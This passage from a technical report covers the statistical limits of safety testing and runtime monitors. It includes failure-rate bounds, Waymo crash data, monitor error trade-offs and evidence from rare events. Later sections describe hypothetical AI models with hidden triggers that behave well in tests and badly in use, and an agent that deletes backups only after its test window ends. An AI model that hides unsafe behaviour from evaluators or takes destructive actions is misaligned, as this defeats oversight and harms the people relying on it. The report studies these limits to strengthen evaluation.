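Operators can also undermine the bound by choosing when to start counting. If they restart the count after every failure without fixing anything, they will eventually get 3,000 clean heatings in a row at any failure rate below 100%. But checking the total repeatedly during one unbroken clean run doesn't weaken the bound, so it doesn't need the correction for repeated checks that the sequential tests described earlier require.

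### When only some failures are visible

The third assumption is often false, and its effect is easy to work out. The following extension is a calculation made for this report. Suppose that each failure leaves a visible trace with probability $d$, independently of the others. The probability of a visible failure in any one heating is then $pd$, so a clean record limits $pd$ to about $3/n$, and the bound on the true failure rate becomes

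$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{nd}.$$

With 3,000 heatings with no recorded failures and $d = 0.1$, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If $d$ may be zero, there is no upper bound.

| Clean trials | All failures visible ($d=1$) | Half visible ($d=0.5$) | One in 10 visible ($d=0.1$) | One in 100 visible ($d=0.01$) | None visible ($d=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | no bound |
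| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | no bound |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | no bound |

More data can make up for poor visibility as long as $d$ is above zero and the operator knows roughly how large it is. The operator can't estimate $d$ from the clean record, because frequent failures that almost never show up can leave the same empty log as rare failures that always do.

An operator can estimate $d$ by causing failures on purpose, for example by heating the plate to 80 °C fifty times under safe conditions and counting the alarms. If the camera misses all fifty, then by the same rule $d$ is below 6%. But $d$ could be zero, so the operator has no bound on overheating. The planted failures must also resemble the real ones. A camera that detects every planted fire may miss every plate that overheats without a flame. An average $d$ across both kinds of failure depends on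 their mix, which is usually unknown.

For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. For police records of these crashes, $d$ is therefore about 0.68, and the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Researchers could estimate this because they also had insurance data and a national telephone survey, which include crashes missing from the police files. The estimate is still approximate because reporting rates may vary from place to place.

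### Driverless cars

Automated driving is a favourable case for this kind of evidence, because serious crashes are hard to miss and companies know how far their cars have driven. Even so, it takes a long time to show that the worst outcomes are rare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the distance needed at hundreds of millions of miles, citing *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND. The 3/n bound gives the same order of magnitude. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it has fewer than one per 100 million miles.

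In 2016 that was a remote prospect, but Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now nearly covered the distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than a benchmark for human drivers on comparable streets, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its figures imply about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

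This is strong evidence about a rate, drawn from a record that contains failures. But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the overall American rate. There has been at least one death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

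Lin and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people use data that companies collect for regulators. California's disengagement reports list the occasions on which test cars left automated mode. Companies test on different roads and report in different ways, so a lower count doesn't show that one company's cars are safer than another's. NHTSA's crash reports cover more serious events, but they can be incomplete or duplicated, and they don't include the number of miles driven. A fleet that drives ten times as far can have more crashes even if its cars are safer.

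Studies that divide crashes by miles, like Waymo's, avoid this problem, but their conclusions apply only where the conditions match. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that would state in advance what capability the evaluator wants to measure, how much exposure the data cover and under which conditions, how events enter the record, and who has access to it. The proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tested it on a deployed system. Such a contract would limit Waymo's claim to crash rates on the non-freeway streets where its cars have driven, in five metropolitan areas. It would also make clear that Waymo compiled the comparison itself, although the underlying crash reports are public.

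An outside study supports the general finding. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, examined 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The rate for crashes of all kinds was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, which the combined figure doesn't show. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a warning from IIHS president David Harkey that current data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. As fleets enter new cities, past miles become a weaker guide to how safely the cars will drive there.

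### A clean benchmark against a single failure

Companies that test language models usually use far smaller samples, often a few hundred harmful prompts. Kaur compares the evidence from a clean result on such a benchmark with the evidence from one observed failure. She considers two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at some rate $p$ and that it gives them at half that rate. She measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against the other.

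Suppose a model is tested on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, to tell whether its rate of harmful answers is $p$ or half of $p$. The strength of the evidence depends on $p$. If $p$ is 0.1%, finding no harmful answers provides 0.375 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and finding exactly one provides 0.625 bits for the higher rate. The two results are equally informative when $p$ is about 0.133%. When $p$ is 1%, both results favor the lower rate, and finding no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one.

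The comparison at 1% is easy to misread because it ignores which hypothesis the evidence favours. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate between two and three times, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. Kaur notes that this happens whenever $p$ is above twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27%. At 1%, a record without failures therefore only favours the lower rate more strongly than a single failure does. A single failure favours the higher rate and is still weaker evidence than a record without failures only when $p$ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

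Kaur's sample sizes are more directly useful. For a harm rate of 1%, 298 clean prompts keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%, which matches the 3/n bound. Rarer harms soon require an impractical number of prompts. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds that the model has the lower of the two rates. She concludes that certifying the absence of such harms requires evidence other than benchmarks. Her calculations assume that the prompts are approximately independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter rule would count more answers as harmful, which could make the category common enough to test. To apply the result to deployment, an evaluator also has to show that the test prompts represent what users will ask.

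A reproduced failure shows that a model can produce a harmful answer, unless the test was mistaken. A record without failures is much less informative, and Kaur shows that when the harm is rare, it provides almost no evidence about whether the model can produce a harmful answer. If a company claims that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent, one reproduced explanation refutes the claim, however many other prompts the model refused.

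## When safe and unsafe states look the same

Because the heated plate looks the same at 40 °C and 80 °C, a monitor that uses only the camera's images must approve the hot plate exactly as often as the cool one. The proof is only a few lines long, so anyone who doubts the result has to reject one of its premises.

### What the observations can determine

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, define this exactly. Let $P_s$ be the distribution of the observations when the world is in state $s$, and let $\tau(s)$ be the value of the quantity in that state. Then $\tau$ is identified if, for every pair of possible states,

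$$P_{s_1} = P_{s_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(s_1) = \tau(s_2).$$

Observations identify $\tau$ only if all states that produce the same observations share the same value of $\tau$. For the plate, $\tau$ is whether it is below 60 °C. The plate produces the same distribution of pictures at 40 °C and 80 °C, but $\tau$ differs, so the pictures do not identify whether the plate is safe.

Sosa and Betancourt's own example is a disease survey that uses an imperfect test. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and 14% of those surveyed test positive. We would expect this result if 5% of people are ill and the test detects 90% of them, but also if 10% are ill and the test detects only half. A larger survey would measure the 14% more precisely but wouldn't help us tell which explanation is correct.

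They also prove that no estimator can converge to the truth in both of two such states. If one did, we could draw small, non-overlapping zones around the two true values, and with enough data the estimate would land in the first zone with probability close to 1 if the first state is true, and in the second zone with probability close to 1 if the second is. But the data have the same distribution in both states, so the estimate does too, and it can't land in each of two separate zones with probability close to 1.

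Whether safety is identified depends on which states are possible and how the operator observes them. Adding a thermometer changes what the operator observes, and limiting the heater so that the plate can't exceed 55 °C changes which states are possible. Either change can make the plate's safety identified, even though the pictures stay the same.

### The part of the state that decides safety

A monitor only needs to detect enough of the hidden state to distinguish safe from unsafe. Suppose a technician sticks a heat-sensitive label on the plate, and the label turns black at 60 °C. The camera still can't distinguish 20 °C from 40 °C, or 80 °C from 100 °C, but it now shows whether the plate is safe. Without the label, a sharper camera that captured every scratch on the metal would collect far more data but still not show whether the plate is safe.

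Control engineers call a system observable if its inputs and sensor readings determine its entire state. They call it functionally observable if the inputs and readings determine a chosen function of the state, such as one temperature or a total. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024) defines functional observability using a record over a finite period, so a single reading may not be enough.

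For linear systems there is an exact test, which Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, use as their starting point. The state $x$ changes according to $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the known input. The sensors measure $y = Cx$, and the quantity of interest is $z = Fx$. Stacking $C, CA, CA^2$ and so on gives a matrix $\mathcal O$, whose rows represent what the sensors reveal over time. The system is functionally observable exactly when

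$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal O\\ F\end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}(\mathcal O),$$

which means that $z$ is a combination of quantities the sensors already reveal.

For example, suppose two heaters draw constant power from one circuit, and a meter measures only their total. Then $\mathcal O$ has one useful row, $[1\;\;1]$. The meter is enough to check a limit on the circuit's total load, because $F$ is also $[1\;\;1]$ and the rank stays at 1. It is not enough to check a limit on the first heater alone, since $F$ is then $[1\;\;0]$ and the rank rises to 2.

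A variable can also be recovered without its own sensor. Montanari and colleagues describe a network of ten variables in which the sensors cannot determine the full state but can determine the one variable of interest. Apart from some special arrangements, which they exclude with a second condition, recovery depends on whether the variable influences something that a sensor measures, directly or through other variables. They applied their method to epidemics, where it can estimate infection levels in places with little testing using data from places with more. The temperature of the heated plate can't be recovered this way because it doesn't influence anything in the pictures.

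*Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) extends the idea to nonlinear systems, and *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) extends it to systems with inputs that the monitor doesn't receive, such as the unrecorded power to the plate's heater.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the idea to monitors that decide when to take control away from a learned controller. Such a monitor only needs to know whether the system is in a safe state. In a model of six mobile-network cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted measurement channel when it had to keep every cell within its limit, and three when the limit applied only to the total load. A limit on three of the six cells brought no improvement over a limit on all of them, so the gain depends on the constraint.

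### The argument in three premises

Suppose the robot asks its monitor for permission to keep the heater on for another minute. The argument starts from three premises:

1. Every possible set of pictures has the same probability at 40 °C as at 80 °C.
2. Keeping the heater on is safe at 40 °C and unsafe at 80 °C.
3. The monitor's verdict depends only on the pictures and, if the monitor uses randomness, on chance.

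Let $m(o)$ be the probability that the monitor approves after receiving the pictures $o$. Its overall probability of approving in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{approve} \mid s) = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, m(o).$$

$P(o \mid s)$ is the same at both temperatures because the pictures are equally probable, and $m(o)$ is the same because the monitor has no other information. The two sums are therefore equal.

This equality forces a trade-off between two kinds of error. False admission, $\alpha$, is the probability of approving the action when the plate is hot. Wrongful refusal, $\beta$, is the probability of refusing it when the plate is cool. The monitor approves the hot plate with probability $\alpha$ and the cool plate with probability $1-\beta$. These probabilities are equal, so $\alpha + \beta = 1$. A monitor that approves everything has $\alpha = 100\%$, one that refuses everything has $\beta = 100\%$,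 and one that tosses a fair coin has 50% of each. Better engineering can reduce one error only by increasing the other by the same amount.

### When the states differ slightly

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, extend the argument to states that produce slightly different observations. They measure the difference by the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event:

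$$\delta = \sup_A |P_x(A) - P_{x'}(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the observations have identical distributions and 1 if the monitor can always tell the states apart. Their theorem is that, for any monitor and any action that is safe in state $x$ and unsafe in state $x'$,

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The proof follows the probability of approval from one state to the other. In the unsafe state, it is at most $\alpha$. Approval is an event that depends only on the observations and chance, so its probability can differ between the two states by at most $\delta$. In the safe state, it is therefore at most $\alpha + \delta$. But it is also at least $1-\beta$ there, by the definition of $\beta$, so

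$$1 - \beta \le \alpha + \delta.$$

Suppose the operator of the heated plate accepts a false admission rate of 1%. The monitor can then approve the safe plate at most 1% of the time if the pictures are identical ($\delta = 0$), and at most 31% of the time if $\delta = 0.3$. To approve 95% of safe plates, the operator would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.94, so the two states would have to look different nearly every time.

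These figures are upper bounds, and the best achievable result can be far lower, depending on the kind of evidence the monitor receives. In all three cases below, $\delta = 0.3$ and the monitor keeps false admissions to 1%.

| What the monitor receives | Highest possible approval rate for the cool plate |
|---|---|
| Water droplets, visible on 31% of cool plates and 1% of hot ones | 31% |
| A noisy reading that follows a bell curve and tends to be higher for hot plates | about 6% |
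| Smoke, visible on 30% of hot plates and never on cool ones | about 1.4% |

The monitor can approve whenever it sees droplets. It should refuse whenever it sees smoke, but 70% of hot plates don't smoke. To keep false admissions at 1%, it can approve only one in 70 of the smoke-free pictures, and since cool plates never smoke, it approves only one in 70 of those too. An occasional sign of danger is therefore useful for raising alarms, but its absence is a poor basis for certifying safety. The inequality can't distinguish the two cases because it involves only the sum of the two errors. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) identifies this as a general limitation of bounds based on total variation.

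The middle row follows from a formula in a companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), by Wan, Du and colleagues. If the average readings for hot and cool plates are $m$ standard deviations apart, the highest approval rate is $\Phi(m - z_{1-\alpha})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below $x$, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point with a fraction $1-\alpha$ below it. A distance of $\delta = 0.3$ corresponds to $m \approx 0.77$, and $z_{0.99} \approx 2.33$.

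In the same companion paper, Wan and colleagues prove that a monitor can distinguish two given states perfectly and still be unable to certify an action. Suppose the plate's temperature depends on both the heater setting and how dusty its cooling fan is, and the monitor receives only the setting. It can distinguish a plate on a low setting with a clean fan from one on a high setting with a dusty fan. But it can't certify the low setting, because a plate on that setting with a very dusty fan might also overheat. A test on only the first two plates would make the monitor look excellent, because it leaves out the low-setting plate with the very dusty fan, which the monitor can't distinguish from the one with the clean fan.

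The inequality also needs care when a robot can propose one action after another. In their draft, Wan and colleagues define false admission over the whole set of actions that a monitor would approve, so the error rate for a single proposal can't be used in its place. Suppose each unsafe proposal has an independent 5% chance of being approved. If every proposal is unsafe and the robot keeps proposing until one is approved, the chance of an unsafe approval is 40% within ten proposals and 92% within fifty.

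Statisticians have long used the mathematics behind the theorem. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that any test between two distributions must risk at least one of its two errors unless the distributions barely overlap. The same idea underlies Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains that researchers use this method to prove that no estimator can always be accurate, by finding two very different values that produce nearly the same data. Wan and colleagues' contribution is to apply this mathematics to the approval of actions.

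### Testing the premises

Two physical states rarely produce exactly the same observations, but the argument also holds when the observations differ slightly. An 80 °C plate might make the air above it shimmer, and a good enough camera might record that. If the shimmer gives $\delta = 0.02$, a monitor with a 1% false admission rate can approve the safe plate at most 3% of the time. A critic therefore has to show that the difference is large, which requires pictures of plates known to be hot. A small difference can add up over many observations, but only if each new observation contributes information.

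Even if most hot plates are easy to recognise, a single hot plate that looks the same as a cold one is enough to block a certificate that covers both.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the action. Switching the heater off is safe at both 40 °C and 80 °C, and so is leaving the plate alone until it cools. The theorem doesn't limit how often a monitor can approve such actions, because they are safe in both states. It is therefore a mistake to call a hidden state "impossible to monitor" without naming the decision that depends on it.

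The third premise holds even if developers trained the monitor on thousands of pictures paired with thermometer readings. That training can improve the rule $m(o)$, but the rule still receives only the current pictures. A human expert who looks at the pictures has the same problem. If the monitor also receives the heater's power draw, that becomes part of the observations, and the operator has to check again whether the two states look the same. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) defines a supervisor as a function of its observations, which makes the third premise part of the definition.

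Knowledge of the design can also rule out the unsafe state, as with the heater that can't heat the plate above 55 °C. The theorem then doesn't apply, but if somebody later fits a stronger heater, the pictures won't show the change.

### The Bayesian reply

The operator may not need certainty. If they know that only one plate in 100 is hot, they can be 99% confident that this one is safe, but that confidence comes from the base rate and would be the same without the camera.

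Bayes' rule updates the odds that the plate is hot by multiplying them by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{hot}\mid o)}{P(\text{cool}\mid o)} = \frac{P(o\mid \text{hot})}{P(o\mid \text{cool})}\times\frac{P(\text{hot})}{P(\text{cool})}.$$

If the pictures are equally probable at both temperatures, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. A 1% prior probability of danger stays at 1% however many pictures of that plate you see. A colleague who starts at 30% also stays at 30%, so the footage can't bring your estimates closer together. By contrast, seeing the water droplets from the table would reduce a 1% probability to about 0.03%, and seeing no droplets would raise it to about 1.4%.

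The Bayesian's 99% and the theorem's $\alpha$ also measure different things. If the operator approves every plate, only 1% of the approved plates are hot, but the false admission rate is 100% because every hot plate is approved. Someone who wants to limit the total number of accidents will care more about the 1%, while someone who relies on the monitor to catch a hot plate needs the false admission rate.

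It can still be reasonable to act on the prior. An operator who wants to minimise expected loss should approve every plate if overheating is less than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, and refuse every plate if it is worse than that. The operator would make the same decision with the camera off. If hot and cool plates are equally common, the prior doesn't help either. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) shows that the chance of a wrong verdict is then at least $\tfrac12(1-\delta)$, which is 50% for identical pictures and 35% for $\delta = 0.3$.

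The prior may rest on excellent evidence. A technician might have measured 10,000 earlier plates and found 100 of them hot. The operator's confidence then comes from those thermometer readings and the assumption that plates still overheat at the same rate. If the thermostat has since worn out and 20% of plates now overheat, the pictures will look the same and the operator's estimate will stay at 1%.

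Pictures can change the estimated probability of danger by showing something that tends to accompany it. Suppose one heating in nine takes place at night, and plates overheat in 5% of night heatings but only 0.5% of day heatings. The overall rate is 1%, and a picture of a dark window rightly raises the estimate to 5%. But the camera shows only that it is night, and somebody had to measure temperatures to learn that plates overheat more often then. Among night heatings, the hot and cool plates still look the same, so the estimate stays at 5% for each of them. Sosa and Betancourt make the more general point that neither Bayesian nor frequentist methods can make up for a poor specification of the problem, including how the data arise.

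### An older result from supervisory control

Control theorists have proved an all-or-nothing version of this result for discrete-event systems, which move from one state to another through separate events, such as a machine starting or a message arriving. A supervisor sees only some of these events and can block only some of them. Two papers from 1988 establish what such a supervisor can achieve: Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*, by Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues.

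The main condition is that two histories the supervisor can't tell apart must not demand conflicting decisions. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call such histories "lookalike" strings. Let $K$ be the set of permitted event sequences and $L$ the set of physically possible ones. For any two lookalike histories $s$ and $s'$ in $K$, and any next event $\sigma$, the core of the condition is

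$$s\sigma \in K \ \text{ and } \ s'\sigma \in L \;\Rightarrow\; s'\sigma \in K.$$

If the event is permitted after one history and possible after the other, it must be permitted after both. Otherwise the supervisor would have to allow it in one case and block it in the other, without being able to distinguish the two. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham state that a supervisor can enforce exactly the behaviour in $K$ if and only if $K$ meets this condition and doesn't require the supervisor to block an event it can't control.

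Wan and colleagues credit this work and describe their result at $\delta = 0$ as its statistical form. They add error probabilities and cover states that look only partly alike, without having to model the system as a sequence of discrete events.

Neither result rules out operating a partly observed system safely. The theorem limits how well a monitor can use its observations to resolve an ambiguity while the system is running. The operator can still exclude the unsafe state by design, choose actions that are safe in both states, or hand over to a separately certified fallback. A monitor that always refuses also satisfies the inequality and makes no false admissions, but it prevents the robot from heating anything. A false admission doesn't always cause an accident, because Wan and colleagues define an action as unsafe in a given state if it lacks a guarantee there, and some actions without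 a guarantee cause no harm.

Ramadge and Wonham's survey includes a system that runs safely even though its supervisor can't observe every event. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections, and they must never occupy the same section at once. Detectors report most of their movements, but one crossing between sections produces no signal, so the supervisor can't always determine where a vehicle is. It therefore keeps the second vehicle at the starting station until the first has entered the last section. The second vehicle may then advance as far as the third section, where it waits until the first has reached its destination. This prevents collisions without detecting exactly when the unreported crossing happens, but it also rules out some safe movements. A model of all the collision-free behaviour has 30 states and 40 transitions, while the supervised system has 26 states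 and 32 transitions. Part of that reduction may come from events that the supervisor can detect but can't prevent.

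## When more monitoring data helps

The distance δ between what a safe and an unsafe state produce can grow as an operator collects more observations, so two states that look alike in one observation may look different over a million. Whether they do depends on how single observations differ between the states, which may be not at all, slightly every time, or only on rare occasions.

### When the observations never differ

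If every possible record has the same probability at 40 °C and at 80 °C, δ is 0 however many pictures the operator takes. A million pictures let the operator estimate the plate's average brightness with a thousandth of the error of a single picture. But the average brightness is the same at both temperatures, so the more precise estimate doesn't help the operator detect the danger.

Choosing observations based on earlier results doesn't help either if no available probe separates the two states. Wan and colleagues consider monitors that choose each probe this way, such as by moving the camera or changing the lighting. If no single probe separates the states, no sequence of probes does, and the trade-off between false admissions and wrongful refusals stays the same as it was after the first picture.

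The condition applies to the record as a whole, which makes it stricter than it sounds. Suppose a reflection on the plate flickers, and half the pictures are bright whether the plate is hot or cool. Successive pictures of a cool plate are unrelated, so two in a row match half the time, while on a hot plate they match 90% of the time. A single picture gives no evidence of the temperature, but a pair has a δ of 0.4, and longer sequences have a higher δ. An operator who kept only one picture an hour to save storage would probably lose all of this evidence.

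The same thing happens when several AI components must all succeed for a task to succeed. Suppose a system has two stages and each fails on 10% of tasks. If they fail on the same tasks, 90% of tasks succeed, but if they fail on different ones, only 80% do. Separate logs of the two stages look the same in both cases, however long the operator keeps them. Matching the logs task by task shows which failures overlap, without any new instrument. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns against the usual shortcut of multiplying the success rates as if failures were independent, which here gives 81% and may be too optimistic. A lower bound on the overall success rate that assumes nothing about how failures overlap is safe but often zero. With ten stages that each succeed 90% of the time, multiplication gives 35%, but the bound is zero because every task could fail at one stage or another.

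### When every observation differs slightly

Now suppose a sensor gives noisy readings that follow a bell curve, and their mean is 0.01 standard deviations higher for a hot plate than for a cool one. The noise in each reading is independent of the rest. One reading is nearly useless, with a δ of about 0.004. Averaging helps because the noise in an average of $T$ readings shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt T$, while the gap between the means stays the same. The two averages therefore lie $0.01\sqrt T$ standard deviations apart, and

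$$\delta_T = 2\Phi(0.005\sqrt{T}) - 1.$$

| Independent readings | δ | Highest approval rate for a cool plate, at 1% false admission |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 160,000 | 0.95 | 95% |

Enough readings can therefore turn a very poor sensor into a good one, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A sensor with a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would need 1,600 readings to reach the last row of the table.

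The plate also has to stay in the same state while the monitor collects readings. At one reading a second, 160,000 readings take about 44 hours. If the plate can go from 40 °C to 80 °C in ten minutes, the monitor can take only 600 readings in that time, and δ reaches only about 0.10. The same sensor could reasonably establish something that changes slowly, such as whether somebody has fitted the wrong heater.

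*The Certification Exponent* (2026) gives a general form of this cost. It concerns logged episodes of decisions, and asks how many of them one needs before concluding that a new decision policy is better than the one that produced the log. If $a$ is the accepted probability of certifying a false claim, the expected number of episodes is at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/a)}{K^*}.$$

Here $K^*$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the closest one under which the claim is false. It is roughly the average evidence per episode. For the plate, the same reasoning gives $K^* = 0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$. With $a = 1\%$, a monitor needs at least 92,000 readings on average to certify a cool plate, even if it can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. As $K^*$ approaches zero, the required number of readings grows without limit.

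The closest states take the longest to distinguish. A monitor might distinguish 40 °C from 200 °C within seconds and still need months to distinguish 59 °C from 61 °C.

### Noise that readings share

The calculation above relies on independent noise, but real readings often share some of their error. The workshop lighting may be slightly off all day, or the sensor may be slightly miscalibrated. Averaging a thousand readings from a miscalibrated sensor does not remove the error caused by the miscalibration.

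Suppose the shared error has standard deviation $s$, on a scale where the independent noise has standard deviation 1. The variance of the average is then $s^2 + 1/T$, and only the second term shrinks as readings accumulate:

$$\delta_T = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.005}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1/T}}\right) - 1.$$

With $s = 0.1$, which would be hard to notice in any single reading, δ never rises above 0.04. Even unlimited readings are then no more informative than 100 independent ones, or $1/s^2$ in general. For independent Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ can grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, even with the best choice of probes, and in practice it may grow more slowly.

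More readings help again if their errors are independent of the earlier ones, for example because they come from separately calibrated sensors. The operator could also put a second plate of known temperature beside the first. If the lighting shifts both readings equally, subtracting one from the other removes the shared error.

The problem is worse if the operator doesn't know about the error. For example, a monitor might average 160,000 readings and use a threshold that wrongly approves a hot plate 1% of the time. As the sensor ages, its readings drift by 0.01 standard deviations towards the cool value. A hot plate now produces the same readings that a cool one used to, and the monitor approves it 95% of the time. With 100 readings, the same drift would have raised the false approval rate from 1% to 1.3%. Averaging more readings makes the monitor sensitive to smaller differences, but it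 doesn't show whether a difference comes from the plate or the sensor.

### When the states differ only on rare events

Some hidden faults usually leave no trace but occasionally leave an obvious one. Suppose a robot with a cracked heating element gives off a visible spark in one heating out of 1,000, while a robot with an intact element never does. Footage of the two robots is otherwise identical.

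Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many trials it takes to see an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The average is 1,000 trials, but there is a 37% chance of seeing no event in that many. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 2,996 trials, and a 99% chance takes 4,606. The 95% figure is consistent with the 3/n bound: if about 3,000 trials pass without an event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 1 in 1,000.

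After $T$ heatings, the distance between the two robots' records is $1 - 0.999^T$, which is 0.10 after 100 heatings and 0.95 after 3,000. A single heating has a δ of 0.001, a quarter of the δ of a single reading from the weak sensor, yet 3,000 heatings separate the records as much as 160,000 readings did. Fewer heatings are needed because a single spark is enough to tell the robots apart, whereas the small signal in a weak reading is obscured by the noise in all the others.

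As with any partly visible failure, the operator needs to know roughly how often a cracked element sparks. If it might spark only once in a million heatings, δ is just 0.003 for 3,000 heatings.

### Rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava's main concern is a model that behaves badly on certain inputs, called triggers, that are very rare in testing but common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that are triggers, $q$ the share of inputs in real use that are triggers, and $L$ the difference in average loss between triggers and ordinary inputs.

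He proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of the model's risk in deployment, using the two-point method. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. If $m$ randomly drawn tests contain no trigger, which happens with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the two models give the same results. But their deployment risks differ by at least $qL$, and an estimate can't be close to both. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is therefore at least

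$$\frac{qL}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and 30% of real use, and the unsafe model always does harm on a trigger and never otherwise. Its deployment risk is 30%, and the safe model's is zero. After 1,000 tests, any estimate of the risk is off by at least 6.8 percentage points on average for one of the two models. This bound is loose by a factor of two. When both models give the same test results, the best compromise is to guess 15%, which is off by 15 points for either model. Allowing for the small chance that a test includes a trigger reduces this to 13.6 points.

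The bound assumes that testers draw their inputs at random. Testers who suspect that snow is a problem can drive in snow, and 20 such drives may be more informative than 100,000 random ones. Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each query after seeing the previous answers. He scatters the triggers so that every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. The resulting bound, $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, is much smaller, about 0.002 percentage points with the numbers above, because triggers scattered in this way are on average as rare in use as in tests. He also shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone with secret information could set off unsafe behaviour in deployment that no efficient tester without the secret could find.

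Srivastava constructed these worst cases, and he acknowledges that they don't show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. His extensions also need care, since one of them, for triggers whose effects are only partly recognisable, gives a bound of zero in the case where he says it matches the original bound. The two-point bound for random tests doesn't depend on that extension, and its proof is short enough to check by hand.

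*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict rare failures before they occur. It starts from the probability that each test query elicits a given behaviour, fits the upper tail of these probabilities, and extrapolates to more queries than anyone could test, possibly billions. This is sensible if the worst queries in a small sample resemble milder versions of the worst queries in a huge one. The method would fail on Srivastava's triggers, because a query that just misses a trigger is no more likely to elicit the behaviour than any other. The paper suggests checking more carefully whether the test set captures the tail and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

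### Conditions that tests never reach

No number of tests will find a trigger that testers have no chance of meeting. In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026), Liu makes this argument for AI agents, which act over many steps and can choose each action based on everything that has happened so far.

Liu calls the agent's decision rule its policy, and the sequence of events leading up to a decision a history. Suppose there is a set $B$ of histories that can occur in deployment but never in the evaluation. For any policy that is safe everywhere, an unsafe policy could copy it on every history the evaluation can reach and fail on $B$. The two policies produce evaluation transcripts with exactly the same distribution, so an auditor who makes no statistical mistake still can't tell them apart.

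For example, an agent that manages a company's files might be tested for an hour at a time but run for weeks in real use. If it started to delete backups after 20 days, it would pass every test, even if we ran another million one-hour tests. As with the plate, δ is 0 at any sample size, though for a different reason. Deleted backups are easy to see, but the tests end before the agent deletes any.

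If the evaluation reaches $B$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per episode, the auditor can detect the fault but may need many episodes. The chance that $N$ episodes include a visit to $B$ is at most $N\varepsilon$, so the number of episodes needed for a given chance of detection grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If one test in 10,000 ran long enough to reach $B$, the auditor would need thousands of tests for even a moderate chance of finding the fault.

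This argument assumes that the unsafe policy is possible, which may not hold for a given agent. If the agent's memory is wiped every hour and nothing in its surroundings reveals how long it has been running, it can't behave differently on day 20. The agent's design then gives the auditor a reason to extend the results from short tests to long use. Liu argues that certification needs some such assumption to link the two.

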